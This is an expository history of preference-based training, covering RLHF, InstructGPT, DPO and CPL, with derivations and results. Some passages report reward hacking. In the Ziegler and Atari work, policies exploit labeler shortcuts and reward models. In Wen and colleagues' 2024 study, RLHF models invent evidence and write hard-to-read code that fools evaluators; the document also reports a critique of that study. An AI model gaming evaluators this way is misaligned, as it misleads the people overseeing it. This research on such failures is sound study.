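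The robot experiments are a documented source of RLHF for text, but RL on text also had its own history. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) describes a method using REINFORCE, an early policy gradient algorithm, with automatic measures of overlap with a reference text as the reward. The method also addressed exposure bias, since the network trained on sequences it had generated itself. In 2018, other researchers used human judgments as the reward for translation. Florian Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model on ratings of 2,500 summaries at about the same time as Ziegler and colleagues did their work.

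### Good style and copied summaries

For the style tasks, 5,000 human choices were enough to train a model whose continuations labelers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. Training on 20,000 choices or collecting them online made little difference.

Summarization went less well. With 60,000 choices, the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copied sentences made up 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% in its news summaries. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. However, they slightly preferred a simpler method that copied the first three sentences of the source.

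Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. The first was that copying is an easy way to be accurate, and they had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. They judged 26 of the policy's 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of its 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only on human-written summaries. The second was that some labelers may have checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the policy was exploiting their shortcut. The simulated hand had earned approval in a similar way, by appearing to grasp an object.

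Online collection helped with summaries. Labelers preferred the online policy on Reddit posts 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its table of results. The online system was hard to run, however, because a bug in any part stopped the whole system. By the time the quality checks identified a careless labeler, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices.

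One bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing the reward alone would probably have produced gibberish, but with both reversed, the model still produced fluent text while being trained to get the lowest scores. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it ended.

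### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

The main summarization policy in 2019 went straight from pretraining to RL. Later projects added supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations between the two. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) had already used demonstrations before RL on games.

Comparisons only help if the policy does something worth comparing. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring, a policy that started at random made no progress from comparisons alone. Ibarz and colleagues therefore first trained the policy on recordings of an expert player, then used comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. The demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. The combined method beat imitation alone in seven of nine games,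 and it outscored the expert in Pong and Enduro, though the expert played Enduro relatively poorly. In most of the experiments, a program made the comparisons using the game's score.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used the same order for Reddit summaries. They fine-tuned models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights on human-written summaries, then started both the policy and the reward model from these fine-tuned models. People then made 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries. The researchers collected the comparisons in large batches, which gave them time to train and monitor the labelers. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other.

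Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-weight model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large trained only on demonstrations, and about 65% for the 6.7-billion-weight model, even after a correction for its longer summaries. These results don't show that comparisons are a better use of labelers' time than demonstrations, because the comparisons took thousands of hours to collect and the researchers could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of new, high-quality demonstrations to test against them.

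They also measured what happens when a policy optimizes a reward model too hard. As they weakened the KL penalty, the summaries first improved and then got worse, even though their predicted scores kept rising. Eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries that people liked less. Ibarz and colleagues had found the same problem when they froze a finished reward model and trained a new policy on it. In three games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the real score collapsed. When people kept labeling clips during training, they could mark down behavior that exploited the reward model as it appeared. Collecting comparisons in batches provides less of this protection because the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so the KL penalty matters more.

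It is less clear that the order itself came from the Atari experiments. Amodei was an author of both papers, but Stiennon and colleagues mention the Atari work only as related research on simulated agents. Since at least 2015, text researchers had also been training networks on examples before applying RL. The Atari experiments used the same order earlier than Stiennon and colleagues did, and may have influenced them.

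### InstructGPT

Each of these experiments covered only one or two kinds of writing. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to almost anything a user might request. They called the resulting models InstructGPT. They wrote that RLHF was originally developed for simple simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano and Schulman were co-authors.

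The team hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three stages:

| Stage | Prompts | What people provided |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 | A written example of a good response |
| Reward model | About 33,000 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO | About 31,000 | Nothing further; the reward model scored the responses |

Ranking several responses to the same prompt is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because ranking four responses gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted, since each response appeared in several pairs. Training on all the pairs from one prompt at once solved this. Most of the comparisons used responses from models trained only on demonstrations, and fewer used responses from models trained with PPO.

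Labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They preferred InstructGPT to the largest model trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time. This result is the best measure of what the comparisons and RL added. On tasks such as summarization, where the response should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's responses included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3's.

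RL also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing ordinary next-token training on pretraining text into the PPO updates. They also cautioned that the model had learned the preferences of a particular group, mainly the labelers and the researchers themselves. Two labelers agreed on which response was better only about 73% of the time.

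### What changed on the way

The central procedure survived the move from robots to text, but much of the rest changed:

| | Simulated robots and Atari, 2017 | Language models, 2019 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What people compare | Two clips of one to two seconds | Two to nine whole responses |
| What the reward model scores | Each step | The whole response |
| Starting policy | Random | A pretrained model, later with SFT |
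| Starting reward model | Random | A language model with a new final layer |
| Choice of questions | Often by disagreement between reward models | Mostly samples from current and earlier policies |
| New comparisons | Throughout training | Online at first, then mostly in batches |
| Limit on distance from a fixed model | None | KL penalty |

Several of these changes follow from pretraining. A pretrained model writes readable text from the start, whereas a random policy would produce gibberish that labelers could not usefully compare. The KL penalty makes sense only because the pretrained model is already a good policy to stay close to.

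Comparing whole responses doesn't identify which parts were good or bad. A person who rejects a 500-token answer may object to one sentence, but the reward model gives the entire answer a single score. PPO then estimates how much each token contributed to that score, using a second network that predicts the final score from the text so far.

Choosing questions by disagreement had already given mixed results in 2017. Ibarz and colleagues dropped it because it did no better than random selection and slowed training. Ziegler and colleagues suggested selecting informative questions as future work, but neither Stiennon and colleagues nor Ouyang and colleagues made it part of their main procedure.

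### Convincing wrong answers

The copied summaries raised the possibility that RLHF teaches a model to satisfy evaluators rather than do the task well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer with the story in front of them. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it.

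After RLHF, evaluators approved the models' output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but it was barely more correct. They also approved more of the wrong answers:

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

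The question-answering models learned to invent more believable evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the question-answering experiments. The reward models never received the story, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible. The model in training received such a short extract that it could not have worked out the answer in 86 to 88% of cases.

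Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, this time with the full story, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, it no longer fell as the predicted reward rose, so the original result also depended on details besides the missing text. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

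The original question-answering experiments are therefore good evidence of what can happen when a reward model cannot check the facts, but poor evidence of how often it happens in well-designed RLHF. The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short, but its reward came from automatic tests rather than a model of human preferences.

Automatic checks have since become a major source of reward. In 2025 and 2026, developers have trained models on mathematics and programming largely by comparing final answers with known ones or by running tests. Reward models trained on preferences remain useful for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply is tactful. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, was trained with automatic checks for reasoning problems and preference models for general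 requests. Automatic checks can also be too weak. Wen and colleagues trained their programming model with a check made up of two simple tests, and it learned to write incorrect programs that passed such tests.

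## 2023 to 2026: preference training without reinforcement learning

RLHF with PPO takes a lot of computation. The policy has to generate new answers throughout training, while a reference model, a reward model and a network that estimates the value of unfinished text run alongside it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University, showed how to train on the same human comparisons with a single supervised loss. DPO uses no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

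### Writing the reward in terms of the policy

DPO keeps RLHF's objective, the expected reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. For a prompt $x$, let

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. After some algebra, the objective for any policy $\pi$ becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

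The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

This formula is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{225}$ answers of 50 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues therefore turned the formula around and solved it for the reward:

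$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. Let $h(y)$ be the log-ratio of an answer, meaning the log of its probability under $\pi^*$ divided by its probability under the reference model. If $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ the other one, then

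$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

DPO puts the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ and minimizes $-\log P(y_w \succ y_l)$ over a fixed set of comparisons.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the two log-ratios are +2 and −1. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to give the preferred answer, and 0.37 times as likely to give the other. The predicted preference is $\sigma(0.1 \times (2 + 1)) = \sigma(0.3) \approx 0.57$, and the loss is 0.55. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical, the prediction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. For the prediction to reach 0.9, the log-ratios would have to differ by about 22. A smaller $\beta$ would require a larger difference, so $\beta$ still controls how far the policy moves from the reference model.

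Each update pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the other's down. The size of the push is proportional to the probability the policy currently gives to the wrong choice, which is 0.43 in this example. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

The scaled log-ratio acts as a reward, which is why the paper's subtitle calls a language model "secretly a reward model". Rafailov and colleagues proved that the log-ratio can represent any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt and affects neither the comparisons nor the best policy. DPO and RLHF therefore have the same ideal solution, but with limited data and imperfect training they can produce different policies.

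The first experiments used models of up to 6 billion weights. In a test on film reviews, a sentiment classifier supplied both the comparisons and the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the true reward. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The evidence on dialogue was weaker because the public PPO model the researchers tried did no better, at any setting they found, than the pretrained model DPO started from.

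### Weighted regression in robot control

Rafailov and colleagues cite four earlier papers for the formula for $\pi^*$. Two concern language models, and two come from work on control: a 2007 paper by Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal on reward-weighted regression, and a 2019 paper by Xue Bin Peng and colleagues on advantage-weighted regression.

Peters and Schaal wanted a robot to find joint commands that move its hand along a desired path. In reward-weighted regression, the robot tries out actions, and supervised learning fits a new policy to them, giving each action a weight of $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward. This is behavior cloning on the robot's own attempts, weighted by reward. If the robot tries two movements equally often from the same position and they earn rewards of 1 and 0, then with $\beta = 1$ the weights are $e \approx 2.72$ and 1, and the new policy chooses the first movement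 73% of the time. This is the same as the best probability for the model that could answer only "yes" or "no", because with enough data the regression produces exactly the old policy multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. Advantage-weighted regression replaces the reward with the advantage, so that an action counts for more only if it did better than usual. It also reuses data from older policies.

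The DPO paper's contribution note is unusually direct evidence that the method descends from robot learning. It credits Archit Sharma with starting the discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to PPO, and Rafael Rafailov with deriving the DPO objective. Chelsea Finn, who had developed MAML and tested it on robots, was one of the supervisors. But the formula also had other sources. In the later paper *From r to Q\**, Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to work on maximum-entropy control instead.

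DPO also goes beyond weighted regression by needing only comparisons and using the rejected answer as an example of what to avoid. Weighted regression needs a numerical reward for every action and never directly lowers any action's probability.

Other groups were also removing RL from preference training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists three concurrent methods. One of them, SLiC-HF, raises the log-probability of the preferred answer until it exceeds the rejected answer's by a set margin, and adds a term that keeps a known good answer likely. The procedure is similar to DPO but is not derived from the RLHF objective.

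### Judging clips by regret

Some of the same researchers soon applied the approach to robots. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robot arms from comparisons of short clips. Finn was again an author, along with Dorsa Sadigh, who had worked on choosing which questions to ask people about driving, and W. Bradley Knox, who had developed TAMER.

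The method, CPL, drops the assumption that people prefer the clip with more total reward. In 2022, Knox and colleagues argued that people judge by regret, meaning how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. Hejna and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns a reward only when it reaches a goal. Suppose the robot moves towards the goal in one clip and away from it in another, but reaches it in neither. Both clips have a total reward of zero, so a model based on total reward predicts that people will choose between them at random.

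The two clips differ in regret. Suppose instead that the robot loses 1 point for every step until it arrives, and that each clip lasts two steps. Both clips have a total reward of −2. In the first, the robot moves two steps closer, which is the best it could do, so its regret is 0. In the second, it moves two steps away. Each of these steps delays its arrival by two steps, one for the wasted move and one to undo it, so its regret is 4. A Bradley–Terry model based on regret predicts a 98% chance that the person will choose the first clip.

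Regret is hard to calculate, because it depends on the best possible behavior, which nobody knows yet. Hejna and colleagues avoided the calculation with a result from maximum-entropy RL, a form of RL that also rewards a policy for varying its actions. In that setting, the negative of an action's regret equals $\alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the reward for variety. The policy's own log-probabilities can therefore take the place of regret. For a clip, let

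$$S = \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount that gives later steps less weight. If $S^+$ belongs to the preferred clip and $S^-$ to the other, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\alpha S^+}}{e^{\alpha S^+} + e^{\alpha S^-}}.$$

The DPO loss is a special case of the CPL loss in which each clip is a single action, both clips start from the same state, and the best policy must stay close to a reference policy. The two methods also share an origin, since the CPL paper credits Rafailov with proposing the link between advantages and probabilities.

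With a loss of this kind, very different policies can fit the same preferences equally well. Suppose a robot has three possible actions, and people compare only the first two and prefer each equally often. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and one with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 both fit these preferences perfectly, but the second usually takes an action that nobody has judged. Hejna and colleagues reduced this risk by multiplying $S^-$ by a number between 0 and 1, which favors policies that keep the recorded actions likely.

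They tested CPL on six Meta-World tasks, using 64-step clips from policies that succeeded about half the time. Their main comparison was with P-IQL, which first learns a reward model and then applies RL to the same recorded data. According to the paper's introduction, CPL beat the RL methods on five of the six tasks when every clip was compared with every other. The results section gives that count for sparser comparisons and adds that CPL did even better with dense ones. When the policy worked from images, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied it on one with dense comparisons, but the two were about equal on most tasks with sparse ones. CPL trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and had less than a quarter as many weights.

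A program, rather than people, made all of these comparisons by calculating them from the regret of an expert policy, so the labels followed exactly the model of human judgment that CPL assumes. Hejna and colleagues also ran a smaller test with real human comparisons of simulated walking and hopping robots. On one hopping dataset with 100 comparisons, CPL scored 109.1 and the next best method scored 88.6. On one walking dataset with 500 comparisons, CPL scored only 48.3, while the other two methods scored 71.6 and 76.6. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the regret model did not fit the walking data because a single person had made the comparisons using rules planned in advance. With so few comparisons, they also had to train a separate model to predict people's choices and label more pairs, which made this version of CPL more complicated than the original.

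In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) extended CPL to data in which people also mark each clip as safe or unsafe. For the safety part of their loss, they took a method for fine-tuning language models and adapted it to control.

### Credit for individual tokens

DPO's derivation treats a whole answer as one action, although a language model chooses one token at a time. Rafailov and colleagues showed in *From r to Q\** that the same loss can also be interpreted token by token.

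A Q-function gives the total future reward to expect after taking a particular action in a particular state and acting as well as possible from then on. The value $V(s)$ is the corresponding total before choosing an action. In the "soft" versions, the totals also include the KL penalty. The best policy then satisfies

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}.$$

A language model already computes its probabilities in this form. It gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, then exponentiates and rescales the scores to get probabilities. We can therefore read the scores as a soft Q-function for some reward, and DPO training as a search for the reward that best explains people's choices.

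On this reading, the scaled log-ratio of a single token is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

It measures how much the token improved the outlook for the answer. Suppose a three-token answer earns a reward of 1 at the end, and the value is 0.5 at the start, 0.6 after the first token and 0.2 after the second. The three tokens then receive credits of +0.1, −0.4 and +0.8, so the second token looks like a mistake that the third corrected. The credits add up to 0.5, which is the reward minus the starting value. Two answers to the same prompt have the same starting value, so that value cancels in a comparison, just as $Z(x)$ did.

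This may let DPO work out which parts of an answer mattered, even though people judge only the whole. For example, Rafailov and colleagues took a summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250k and the job to a management position. The DPO model's token credits singled out both errors and changed little elsewhere. The theory also implies that searching for a high-probability answer from a DPO model amounts to searching for a high-reward one. Keeping five candidate continuations at each step instead of one raised the model's win rate against the summaries people had preferred in the test data by 10 to 15%.

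The new interpretation does not change the algorithm or guarantee that DPO assigns credit correctly from a limited number of comparisons. The evidence that it does so is a few selected examples, which Rafailov and colleagues call qualitative. The result also depends on text having discrete actions and known dynamics. Rafailov and colleagues note that it does not generally hold in continuous spaces, so it does not apply to most robot controllers.

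### Preferred answers that become less likely

During DPO training, the probability of the preferred answers often falls. The loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In the worked example, they were +2 and −1. Log-ratios of −5 and −8 would give the same prediction of 0.57, but the policy would be far less likely than the reference model to give either answer. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may not appear in the data. CPL has the same weakness, as the robot with three actions illustrates.

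Rafailov and colleagues argue that one should expect some decline. The average log-ratio of answers sampled from the reference model equals the negative of the KL divergence with the reference model as its first argument, so any change in the policy makes this average negative. When the "yes" or "no" model moved from equal probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence was 0.511 and the average was −0.511. Researchers often prepare the reference model by fine-tuning it on the preferred answers, which makes those answers typical of its output, so their average has to fall too.

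The argument explains the decline but doesn't show that it is harmless, and Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that shifting probability to answers outside the data could cause overfitting. A common remedy is to add an SFT loss on the preferred answers, much as SLiC-HF does. This may be unnecessary when the model trains on its own recent answers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the added loss did not help in that case, and that the preferred answers did not become much less likely in the first place.

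A policy can also exploit errors in DPO's built-in reward, even though DPO has no separate reward model. In the search experiment, keeping more than five candidates produced extremely long summaries and lowered the win rate. Ordinary RLHF computes the KL penalty on answers the policy generates during training, but DPO doesn't use those answers, so it can't detect when they become strange. One proposed change to the loss, in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO Alignment* (2025), combines corrections for faulty labels, over-optimization and excessive length. In the paper's online test, the version with all three corrections had the highest length-adjusted win rate.

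### Fixed data and fresh data

DPO's most important practical limitation is its fixed dataset. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes that training on such data can reinforce the bad habits of whichever model wrote the answers. As the policy changes, the comparisons also become less informative about its current answers. The 2017 Pong experiments failed for a similar reason when researchers collected all the comparisons at the start.

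Lanchantin and colleagues measured the effect by varying how often they refreshed the data. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. In the offline version, this model generated all the answers before training. In the online version, the current policy generated new answers at every step. For mathematics, each pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer, identified by an automatic check. For general requests, a reward model scored several answers, and the best and worst formed a pair. They also tested GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

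| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new answers from an updated model every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Math500 is a set of mathematics problems. AlpacaEval uses a language model, here a version of GPT-4, to compare answers to general requests. Online DPO matched or beat GRPO on both, so DPO's loss does not explain why the offline version did worse. In mathematics, the training answers did not have to come from the latest version of the model. Updating the model that wrote them every 100 steps gave 58.9% on Math500, although the same interval made training unstable on general requests. All of these results come from one starting model.

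Online DPO gives up much of the simplicity that made DPO attractive. The policy again generates answers during training, and an automatic check or a reward model has to score them. The loss is still supervised, but the training loop is hard to distinguish from RL.

Fresh data may be only part of the explanation. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) point out that iterative DPO, which refreshes its data in a few large rounds, also uses a separate preference model to label the new answers. They tested whether that model helps by itself, using a method called DP3O that never generates new answers. DP3O fits a preference model to the original comparisons, then trains the policy to match both that model's predicted probabilities and the original labels.

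In their main experiment, a larger reward model stood in for human judgment. The average win rate was 63.3% for offline DPO, 68.0% for DP3O and 72.7% for iterative DPO, so the separate preference model closed half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO without fresh data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the preference model's simpler output, which is one number for each answer, whereas DPO has to express the same preference through the probabilities of thousands of possible tokens. The separate model could not memorize randomly flipped labels, while DPO's version could.

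Iterative DPO is also vulnerable to a bad preference model, because that model chooses all of its training pairs. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the labels, iterative DPO's win rate dropped to 11.3%, compared with 37.6% for offline DPO. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) adds that the kind of answers a model needs changes during training, so the newest data may not be best at every stage.

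### Robots that take written instructions

Vision-language-action models control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Many started as models of images and text, so methods from language model training are a natural choice. *WMPO* (2025) applied the standard DPO loss to such a model, using the original policy as the reference and pairing successful attempts at a task with failed ones. DPO could reuse each attempt many times, but its performance leveled off because the data never changed. The paper's main method, which keeps updating the policy using a learned model of the world, continued to improve as the robot made more attempts. With 128 real attempts, it was already 9.8 percentage points ahead of the best of the alternatives, which included DPO and GRPO.

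Forming the pairs is also harder with robots. DPO's normalizing term cancels only if both answers follow the same prompt, which is easy to arrange in text. For a robot, the equivalent is two attempts that start with every object in the same place. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that GRAPE, an earlier method that compares whole attempts, needs pairs that are infeasible to collect in real use. The paper's method trains instead on interventions, in which a person takes over while the robot is working. As in DAgger, the human help then applies to situations that the robot reached by itself.

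## 2024 to 2025: whether copying errors grow in text as in robot control

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are both forms of behavior cloning, so a language model's small mistakes might multiply as a cloned driving policy's can. If they do, long answers should almost never be correct.

### An argument that long answers must fail

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Meta and New York University, put this worry into one formula in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

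$$(1-e)^n.$$

If $e$ is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is right about once in 23,000 attempts. On his slide, LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on three assumptions that Miranda (2026) sets out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: every token has the same chance of error, the errors are independent, and the model can never recover from one. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a podcast interview quoted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*.

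Some tokens are much harder to get right than others. In a 1,000-token solution to a mathematics problem, perhaps ten tokens determine the method and the rest follow almost automatically. If those ten each have a 1% chance of error and the others have none, the solution is right about 90% of the time, however many other tokens it contains.

A model can also notice a mistake and correct it, or a program such as a proof checker can reject a bad step so that the model tries again. Suppose a model goes off track with probability 0.01 at each token and, while off track, returns with probability 0.1 at each token. Its chance of being on track settles at $0.1/(0.1+0.01)$, or about 91%, instead of falling to zero. Miranda proposed checking which of the two formulas better fits the success rates of real systems, but did not report results.

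### Counting mistakes per answer

The formula also treats $e$ as fixed, but $e$ depends on the training data, and longer demonstrations contain more tokens to learn from. Foster and colleagues worked out how this affects behavior cloning with the loss $-\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, the same loss used to train language models.

Their simplest result is for a deterministic expert, which always takes the same action in the same state. Let $N$ be the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner can choose from, and $R$ the largest total reward possible in an episode. If $J$ now stands for expected total reward, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

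$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

The horizon does not appear in the bound. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the learner chooses from a million policies, and $\delta$ is 0.05. With 10,000 demonstrations, the learner's success rate is at most 1.4 percentage points below the expert's, whether the answers are 100 or 10,000 tokens long.

The proof compares whole episodes instead of single steps:

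1. The losses for the tokens in a demonstration add up to the negative log-probability of the whole demonstration. Minimizing them therefore fits the probabilities of complete episodes.
2. A standard theorem limits how far the fitted probabilities can be from the expert's. It measures the gap by the squared Hellinger distance, $\sum_i (\sqrt{P_i} - \sqrt{Q_i})^2$, which is 0 for identical distributions and never more than 2. The limit is $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$, however long the episodes are.
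3. When the expert is deterministic, the chance that the learner departs from it anywhere in an episode is at most four times this distance.
4. That chance is the same whether the learner or the expert is in control, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. What happens afterwards doesn't matter, since the episode already counts as a failure.
5. An episode with no disagreement earns the expert's reward, and any other episode loses at most $R$.

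In the example, the learner departs from the expert in at most 1.4% of episodes. If answers are 1,000 tokens long, that is an average of at most 0.000014 first mistakes per token. For answers of 10,000 tokens, the limit is a tenth of that, so LeCun's $e$ shrinks as answers get longer.

This is consistent with the older bound, which grows with the square of the horizon. The older bound starts from an error rate averaged over all steps, which can be low even if the learner often makes a mistake at the first step, as in the three-state example. Foster and colleagues start from the number of demonstrations. Every demonstration includes a first step, so a learner with enough demonstrations would rarely get that step wrong.

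### What the result requires

One of the policies available to the learner has to match the expert exactly. The total reward also needs a fixed maximum, and the policy has to use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. Without shared parameters, $\log|\Pi|$ itself grows with the horizon. For deterministic experts, the bound on lost reward grows as follows:

| Total reward | Shared parameters | Separate parameters for each step |
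|---|---|---|
| Fixed maximum, such as 1 for a right answer | No growth | In proportion to the horizon |
| Up to 1 at every step | In proportion to the horizon | With the square of the horizon |

The bound also applies only to learners trained on demonstrations as long as the text they must produce. It does not guarantee that a model trained on 100-token answers can write 10,000-token ones.

The bound also does not predict how often a real language model will fail. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has up to $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ possible settings. Counting each as a separate policy makes $\log|\Pi|$ about 11 billion, and the bound would then need roughly 90 billion demonstrations to be useful. Foster and colleagues have tighter versions for some simpler kinds of policy, but for large networks the result is useful mainly for showing how error depends on length.

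Under the same conditions, they proved that no method of questioning the expert during training, including DAgger, can improve on this dependence for every class of policies. Questioning the expert can still help with particular tasks. In one example, the expert's first move is very hard to copy, but the right second move is easy to learn whatever the first one was. DAgger needs only a few episodes in this case, while a learner trained on recorded demonstrations has to learn the difficult first move.

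### Experts that vary their answers

People answer the same question in different ways, so the expert behind a collection of text is stochastic. Two good answers can then differ at the second word, and a disagreement no longer indicates a mistake. Foster and colleagues needed a different proof for this case, and the bound is weaker. Leaving out constants and the dependence on $\delta$, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \log|\Pi|}{N}} + \frac{R\,\log N\,\log|\Pi|}{N},$$

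where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's own random choices affect the reward it can expect. For a deterministic expert, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the first term vanishes.

Since $\sigma^2$ is at most $R^2$, the bound still doesn't grow with the horizon when the total reward has a fixed maximum. But it shrinks more slowly with more data: a hundred times as many demonstrations reduce the first term by a factor of ten, compared with a factor of a hundred for the deterministic expert's bound.

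If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the horizon, even when the steps share parameters. Foster and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case, even if it can question the expert. The number of demonstrations grows only in proportion to the horizon if no single choice changes the expected reward by more than a fixed amount.

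### A walker, a game and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to copy other networks. The learner always had the same design as its expert, so in principle it could match the expert exactly. The researchers scaled the rewards to keep the expert's total about the same at every horizon.

In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure walks to the right by moving its joints. In BeamRider, an Atari game, the player shoots enemies. The horizon ranged from 50 to 500 steps in both. For a given number of demonstrations, lengthening the horizon barely changed the gap between learner and expert in Walker2d and slightly narrowed it in BeamRider. The researchers suggested that longer demonstrations helped because they contain more data.

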